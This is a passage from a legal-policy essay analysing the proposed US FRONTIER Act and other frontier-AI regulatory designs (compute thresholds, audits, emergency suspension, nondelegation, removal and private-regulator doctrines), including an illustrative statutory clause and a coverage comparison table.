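The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety documents. It would also have let CAISI issue "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run a system of licensed auditors. Bullock considered this rulemaking power one of the draft's main advantages over state laws, but he opposed the draft as written because it would have overridden too many of those laws.

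The earlier proposal was never introduced in that form. Its part on frontier models became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to make rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes that power as "narrow," although the bill keeps the earlier clause on "any other rules reasonably necessary." Bullock has called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

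The bill has no findings or statement of purpose, but its definitions serve much of the same purpose. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. The licensed auditors must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. There is no agreed way to weigh a medical discovery against a small chance of fifty deaths, but the test is still more specific than the "public interest" standard that the Court has accepted for broadcasting.

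The bill follows LawAI's advice in places. It expressly directs the Under Secretary to set criteria for two of its defined terms, and it expressly allows changes to the definition of "frontier model." But the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the threshold of 10^26 operations, and may not lower it. This limit conflicts with the rest of the clause. The clause's stated goal is to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the factors it lists include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who followed the goal and the factors could therefore conclude that the threshold should be lowered, but would have no power under the clause to lower it.

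King makes the same objection, since a developer with better algorithms could match today's leading models using fewer operations. He recommends allowing the threshold to be raised or lowered and adding benchmark results as a second trigger. He also found the SB 1047 problem elsewhere in the bill. To count as "very large," a developer must have both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company that spent far more but sold nothing would avoid the strictest audits.

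The clause on thresholds, which determines who has to comply, also contains a drafting slip. It refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, because the letters match the order of the terms.

The FRONTIER Act only partly supplies the enforcement power that Bullock found missing from the earlier draft. After a critical audit, a very large developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. Penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to breaches of duties such as hiring an auditor, granting access and filing reports. No provision plainly punishes a developer for continuing with precautions that the auditor has called inadequate.

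A similar gap affects the agency's own rules. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and Trahan's office assumes in its summary that frameworks must meet them. But the section that requires a framework, and sets the penalty for not having a proper one, doesn't mention those rules. Unless a sentence is added to state the duty, the government would have to argue that it was implied, which is the kind of argument Bullock wanted to avoid.

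The new remedy lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model in an emergency, on a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The finding must state its factual basis, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. This power closely resembles the one in *Touby*. One weakness is that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is remote, so the word "imminent" may add very little.

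The second weakness is the provisional order, which can last 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer can ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But courts can hear only constitutional claims against the order until a final one follows. If none does, the developer might never get to argue in court that the order lacked a factual basis, even though willfully violating it carries up to ten years in prison. A judge could read the bill as allowing that defense at a criminal trial, as the Court did in *Touby*, but Congress would do better to write the defense into the bill.

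The bill also addresses part of Bullock's complaint about the improvised export order against Anthropic. It makes this section the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still act on other grounds.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Obernolte and his cosponsors proposed it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August, one Democrat was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared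 Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### A sample clause

The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any bill. It assumes a statute that defines "foundation model" and "catastrophic risk" as the FRONTIER Act does.

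> (1) The Under Secretary shall by rule define "frontier model" to cover the foundation models that present a catastrophic risk, and no others.
>
> (2) The rule may use training compute, tested capabilities or any other measurable feature of a model. The Under Secretary may change the measure and raise or lower any threshold.
>
> (3) The Under Secretary may extend the rule to more models only after finding in writing, based on published evidence, that those models present a catastrophic risk and that their developers can tell in time that the rule covers them.
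>
> (4) The definition triggers only the reporting and audit duties in this Act. It does not authorize the Under Secretary to require a license to train or release a model.
>
> (5) When no such rule is in force, "frontier model" means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The clause should be fairly safe under the present nondelegation test. Paragraph 1 states a policy with a single aim, paragraph 3 requires findings of some substance, and paragraph 4 keeps the agency's power modest. The clause might even pass Gorsuch's test, since Congress has chosen the duties and the agency mostly finds facts, although a skeptical judge could call the choice of measure a policy decision. Paragraph 5 is meant to keep the statute working if a court strikes down the agency's power, whereas SB 1047's fallback dealt only with an agency that failed to act.

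A major questions challenge would be difficult because paragraph 2 names the power to change the measure, which is the power that LawAI's hypothetical developer disputes. The drawback is that, under paragraph 4, Congress would have to pass another law if licensing ever became necessary.

Under *Loper Bright*, the choice of measure would belong to the agency, while judges would still decide what "foundation model" and "catastrophic risk" mean.

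Suppose a developer spends $2 million to train a general model using 10^24 operations. The model performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and it can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Text | Would it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, once Commerce changed its technical conditions |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | Yes, if a developer could reasonably have expected that performance from that much compute |
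| SB 1047, final version | No, unless the legislature changed the cost floor |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission designated it |
| FRONTIER Act | No, unless Congress lowered the threshold |
| Sample clause | Yes, once the agency made its findings and issued a rule |

The FRONTIER Act would not cover this model even in an emergency, because the Secretary's power to suspend a model depends on the same definition. The sample clause would cover it eventually, but a normal rulemaking could take a year or more, so Congress would probably want to let the agency issue this kind of rule first and take comments later. The clause also sets two fixed requirements for a foundation model, broad training data and a general-use design, and a small system built only to design proteins might meet neither. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and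 a careful drafter would want a similar provision.

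## How other legal writers would design the agency

The sample clause lets an agency choose how to identify frontier models but reserves licensing for Congress. Some other writers would give the agency far more power, others would give it far less, and a proposal that gained support in 2026 would give much of the work to a private body.

### How much discretion to give

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider two policies that would need a powerful agency. The first would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model, much as companies need approval for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The second would let the government classify AI research as secret. They think no existing agency could do either. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which they read as a law for securing supplies rather than restricting products.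 They want Congress to grant the power explicitly, though they don't think it has to list every policy.

Mark and Scher worry mainly about delay. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can add 90 more. An agency that puts the same questions to ten or more people also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say clearance can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's 60-day review is included. The agency might need a new clearance each time it updated its safety requirements.

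They therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. An agency can already skip public comment if it has "good cause," and about a third of federal rules came out without advance notice, according to a 2012 government survey. But courts read that exception narrowly, and one judge blocked a mask mandate for public transport because the government had misused the exception. An exemption written into the statute would be much safer in court. LawAI lists several of the same shortcuts as options for Congress.

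None of these writers would excuse the agency from giving reasons. Courts strike down arbitrary rules, so the agency would still need evidence for every test it adopted. Mark and Scher expect AI to advance faster than an agency can gather that evidence. These writers also say little about nondelegation and concentrate on the major questions doctrine. Explicit wording in the statute answers a major questions challenge, but a licensing power this large would probably also need detailed guidance from Congress to survive a nondelegation challenge.

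Their precedent for secret research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that Act, information about making or using atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private researcher, until the government declassifies it. A frontier AI statute could likewise cover a broad class of models and let an agency exempt the harmless ones. Congress would then have made the main decision about coverage itself, but the statute would burden many developers until the agency exempted them.

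The Act is a less secure precedent for secrecy than its age suggests, because only one court has squarely considered whether automatic secrecy violates the First Amendment. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher think the government would have to prove that publishing the AI research would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which would be difficult for a risk that is still partly speculative.

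The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research organization, published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would create a Frontier AI Administration and require a permit to deploy the largest general-purpose systems. Developers that spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. The agency's head could revise the technical definitions by rule to keep up with changes such as better algorithms. This means the head could lower a threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't allow.

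In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed an earlier version of the bill, from 2024. It required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights and deployment. Officials would score each application on factors including the applicant's reputation, but the bill mostly did not specify a passing score. Mowshowitz thought developers could game any fixed set of technical rules, so officials would need some discretion. But they could also use that discretion to favor insiders or refuse a permit to someone they disliked.

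The scoring is more vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge than the flexible definitions. A court can check the definitions against their purpose, which is to keep covering systems that pose major security risks. But the scoring is a list of considerations with no passing mark, so a rejected applicant has very little to enforce. The 2024 bill also leaned toward stricter thresholds. Mowshowitz noted that it required the agency to check every year whether its thresholds were adequate, and he wanted the agency to check whether they were still necessary.

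*The Once and Future Legislature* (Bull 2025), published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against broad agency power, makes the case for a more detailed statute. Bull examined the laws behind the major regulations that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018. He found that Congress had given at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time, and that where it hadn't, it had often told the agency how to work out the details. This is a good answer to the claim that a few thousand congressional staff can't write detailed laws. Bull thinks members often choose to be vague because they can take credit for tackling a problem without answering for the solution.

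Bull thinks Congress should decide whether to regulate and how strictly, for instance by requiring that a rule's safety benefits exceed its costs. Either Congress or the agency can then set the technical standard. He accepts that Congress almost never sets a number that depends on technical fact-finding, such as the permitted concentration of lead in drinking water. A compute threshold is such a number, so his position is closer to LawAI's than it first appears. Congress could state which risks justify coverage and what duties follow, and leave the threshold to the agency.

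His evidence doesn't show that Congress could keep such a law up to date. He measured how detailed enacted statutes were, and a detailed AI statute might need revision every couple of years. He also suggests that as many as six justices may want a stricter nondelegation doctrine, but only three dissented in *Consumers' Research*.

LawAI is closest to the Center for AI Policy on definitions, since both would let an agency change the metric as well as the numerical threshold. But the Center's bill combines that discretion with a permit requirement, while Winter and Bullock oppose heavy regulation for now. Bullock is closer to Bull on enforcement, which he wants Congress to write into the statute.

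### How courts should police the grant

LawAI's papers on definitions mostly take the courts' doctrines as given and advise Congress on how to draft around them. Several law professors and former officials have asked which doctrines courts should use and how much difference the doctrines make.

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so Adler, in *The Delegation Doctrine*, would have courts ask in every case whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims. He would drop the separate category of major questions because he thinks any line between major and ordinary questions is arbitrary. Judges would still want more evidence that Congress had granted a power if it was enormous or unprecedented.

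Adler illustrates this with tobacco. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over cigarettes. He argues that deferring to the agency would have let it decide whether the law applied to tobacco, which is a choice for Congress. An agency that could interpret "frontier model" as it liked, without an express grant of that authority, would have a similar power over AI developers.

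Adler's approach might help the agency in LawAI's hypothetical about the Bureau of Industry and Security, because the instruction to update the "technical conditions" is fairly good evidence that Congress meant the bureau to choose the measure. A court that began by labeling the case a major question might give those words less weight. But Adler has no formula for how much evidence is enough, so a judge hostile to regulation would have nearly as much discretion as before.

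The law has moved partly in his direction since he wrote. Barrett reads the major questions doctrine as ordinary interpretation with attention to context, which is close to his view. He thought judges could rein in *Chevron* deference without abandoning it, but the Court went further and abandoned it in *Loper Bright*.

Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission, is more pessimistic. They warned that the doctrine would "handcuff" an expert AI agency even if Congress created it to regulate AI. Their best argument is that courts want clear words, but lawmakers may agree on a bill only because its words are vague. Both men worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Justice Scalia called a "model of ambiguity," and they said it could not have passed without that ambiguity. They also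 feared that years of doubt about an agency's powers would discourage investment in companies willing to meet higher standards. To get around the courts, they suggested that governments buy AI only from companies that keep to agreed safety commitments.

So far the Court hasn't used the doctrine the way they feared. Its major cases have involved new powers claimed under older statutes. Vague provisions can also survive in court. The universal service program, which survived a nondelegation challenge in *Consumers' Research*, comes from the same 1996 Act. The Brookings warning applies more strongly when a statute is older and the agency is applying it to systems that Congress never imagined, as in LawAI's example.

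In *Nondelegation As Constitutional Symbolism*, Hickman (2021) doubted that a revived nondelegation doctrine would change much. Courts would apply the stricter tests that Gorsuch and Kavanaugh had suggested to one statutory provision at a time, and only Thomas had shown interest in anything more sweeping. Millions of people and businesses had also arranged their affairs around existing regulations, which gave the Court a strong reason for caution. Hickman made this prediction even though she believes the present system conflicts to some degree with Article I.

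*Consumers' Research* left the old test in place, so nobody knows whether she was right about a new one. Even if she was, her argument is less reassuring for a frontier AI agency than for an old agency. Nobody would yet have relied on the new agency's rules, and a Court that wanted to make a symbolic point could strike down one new provision without disrupting much else. So LawAI's advice to give the agency meaningful guidance, in case the Court adopts a stricter test, is sensible even if that test would leave most of the government untouched.

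### An office inside Commerce

The FRONTIER Act would give its rulemaking power to an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Constitution lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior" officers, meaning those who work under a superior, so this arrangement is probably valid if the Secretary really supervises the Under Secretary. Its main advantage is clear responsibility, since the Under Secretary answers to the Secretary, who answers to the President.

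That is also the main objection. A President could use the office to reward friendly companies or punish others, and the Commerce Department's secret order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly the department can act. Winter and Bullock recommend oversight by Congress and the White House, which fits an office of this kind, but White House oversight would not protect against misuse by the White House itself.

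Congress could instead give the rules to CAISI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the earlier House draft would have made CAISI the government's technical authority on frontier AI, to evaluate models and develop voluntary standards. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, as Mark and Scher point out, has no general power to enforce its standards. Companies may be more open with an evaluator that can't penalize them, which would be a reason to keep testing and enforcement in separate offices.

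### An independent commission

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed an independent alternative in 2023, a Digital Consumer Protection Commission with duties ranging from competition and privacy to national security. They argued that Congress is too slow and lacks technical expertise, and that lobbyists can easily defeat its efforts one at a time. Brookings broadly supported the idea. A commission is attractive for frontier AI because no single politician would control decisions that could make or ruin a company.

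*Trump v. Slaughter* removed the main legal support for that independence. In 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because their service didn't fit his priorities. The Supreme Court held that he could, since the FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, all of which is executive power. A commission that licensed AI developers would do the same things, so Congress almost certainly couldn't protect its members from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI regulator would lack.

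Congress still has other ways to restrain a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. But a President who can fire members can leave a commission unable to act. Rules like these can stop a President from using the commission against a company, but they can't make the commission regulate a company. They would also slow down an agency that Mark and Scher already think would be too slow.

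The ruling also makes a broad grant of power harder to take back. Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power without the removal protections. Gorsuch added that Congress would now probably need enough votes to override a veto to take power back, because a President is unlikely to sign away his own regulatory power. An expiry date would help, particularly in a flexible AI statute, because the power would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

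### Private auditors and self-regulation

The government could instead leave much of the work to private experts paid by the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that a separate constitutional rule bars the government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private person or organization. Private parties can help only under a federal agency that has authority over their work.

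Two coal cases established the rule. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that bound everyone else in the district. The Court objected to letting businesses regulate their own competitors. Congress amended the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

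In *Consumers' Research*, the Court used the same reasoning to uphold the role of the private company that helps run the Universal Service Fund. The company estimates the Fund's expenses, but the Federal Communications Commission can revise its figures and sets the final charge. The challengers said the agency rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that it is enough if the private body's recommendations can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given."

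The law is less settled on whether a private body can enforce rules. A federal law lets a private Horseracing Authority propose rules on doping and track safety and help enforce them under FTC oversight. The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first, and its penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or an administrative judge pauses them. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that this gave a private body executive power, and that review at the end of the process came too late. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, noting that the FTC can review penalties and could issue a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acts. As of September 8, 2026, requests for the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict were pending.

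An AI body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, would raise all these issues together. FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates American securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Leading AI developers would have to join and pay for a similar body, which would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. It would enforce its own rules, which a government agency could veto. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the idea's supporters. The body could draw on the industry's money and expertise, and many supporters see it as a middle course between leaving companies alone and having the government regulate them directly.

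Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that the Constitution rules out an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. People who exercise significant federal authority in a continuing office must be appointed in one of the ways the Appointments Clause allows, such as nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's staff examine firms, write rules and enforce federal securities law, but none of them were appointed in any of those ways. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional, so a copy for AI would be too.

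His foundation made that argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, but he cites no ruling that accepts it, and FINRA still regulates the country's brokers. A court would probably first ask whether such a body is really private. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because the government created it, set its goals and controlled its board, regardless of what the statute called it. An AI regulator set up the same way would need properly appointed officers and an intelligible principle. If a court considered it private, the regulator would have to stay under an agency's control. This creates a problem for supporters, because tighter government control would help a private regulator meet that requirement but also make a court more likely to treat it as part of the government.

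Government supervision probably solves the problem for rules, as long as no rule binds developers until an agency approves it. It may not be enough for investigations and penalties while the appeals courts disagree. It also doesn't fully answer Morgan, because the Appointments Clause concerns who exercises the power, and later review by someone else doesn't change that. The safest design would let private experts test models and report what they find, while properly appointed officials write the rules, decide on permits and impose penalties.

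The Center for AI Policy's bill mostly follows that division, since the agency reviews each audit before it issues a permit. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act also have a narrower job than FINRA does. If Congress closes the enforcement gap that Bullock identified, it should let the Under Secretary decide what happens when a company fails an audit. If failing led automatically to a ban, a private auditor would effectively decide whether the company could stay in business.

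A FINRA for AI might also repeat the problem in *Carter Coal*. If the largest laboratories dominated its board, they would be writing rules for smaller rivals, and an agency that approved everything they proposed might still satisfy the test in *Consumers' Research*. That test also does not protect against the lenient auditors Bullock expects. To catch them, an agency would need its own technical staff, with much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to supply.
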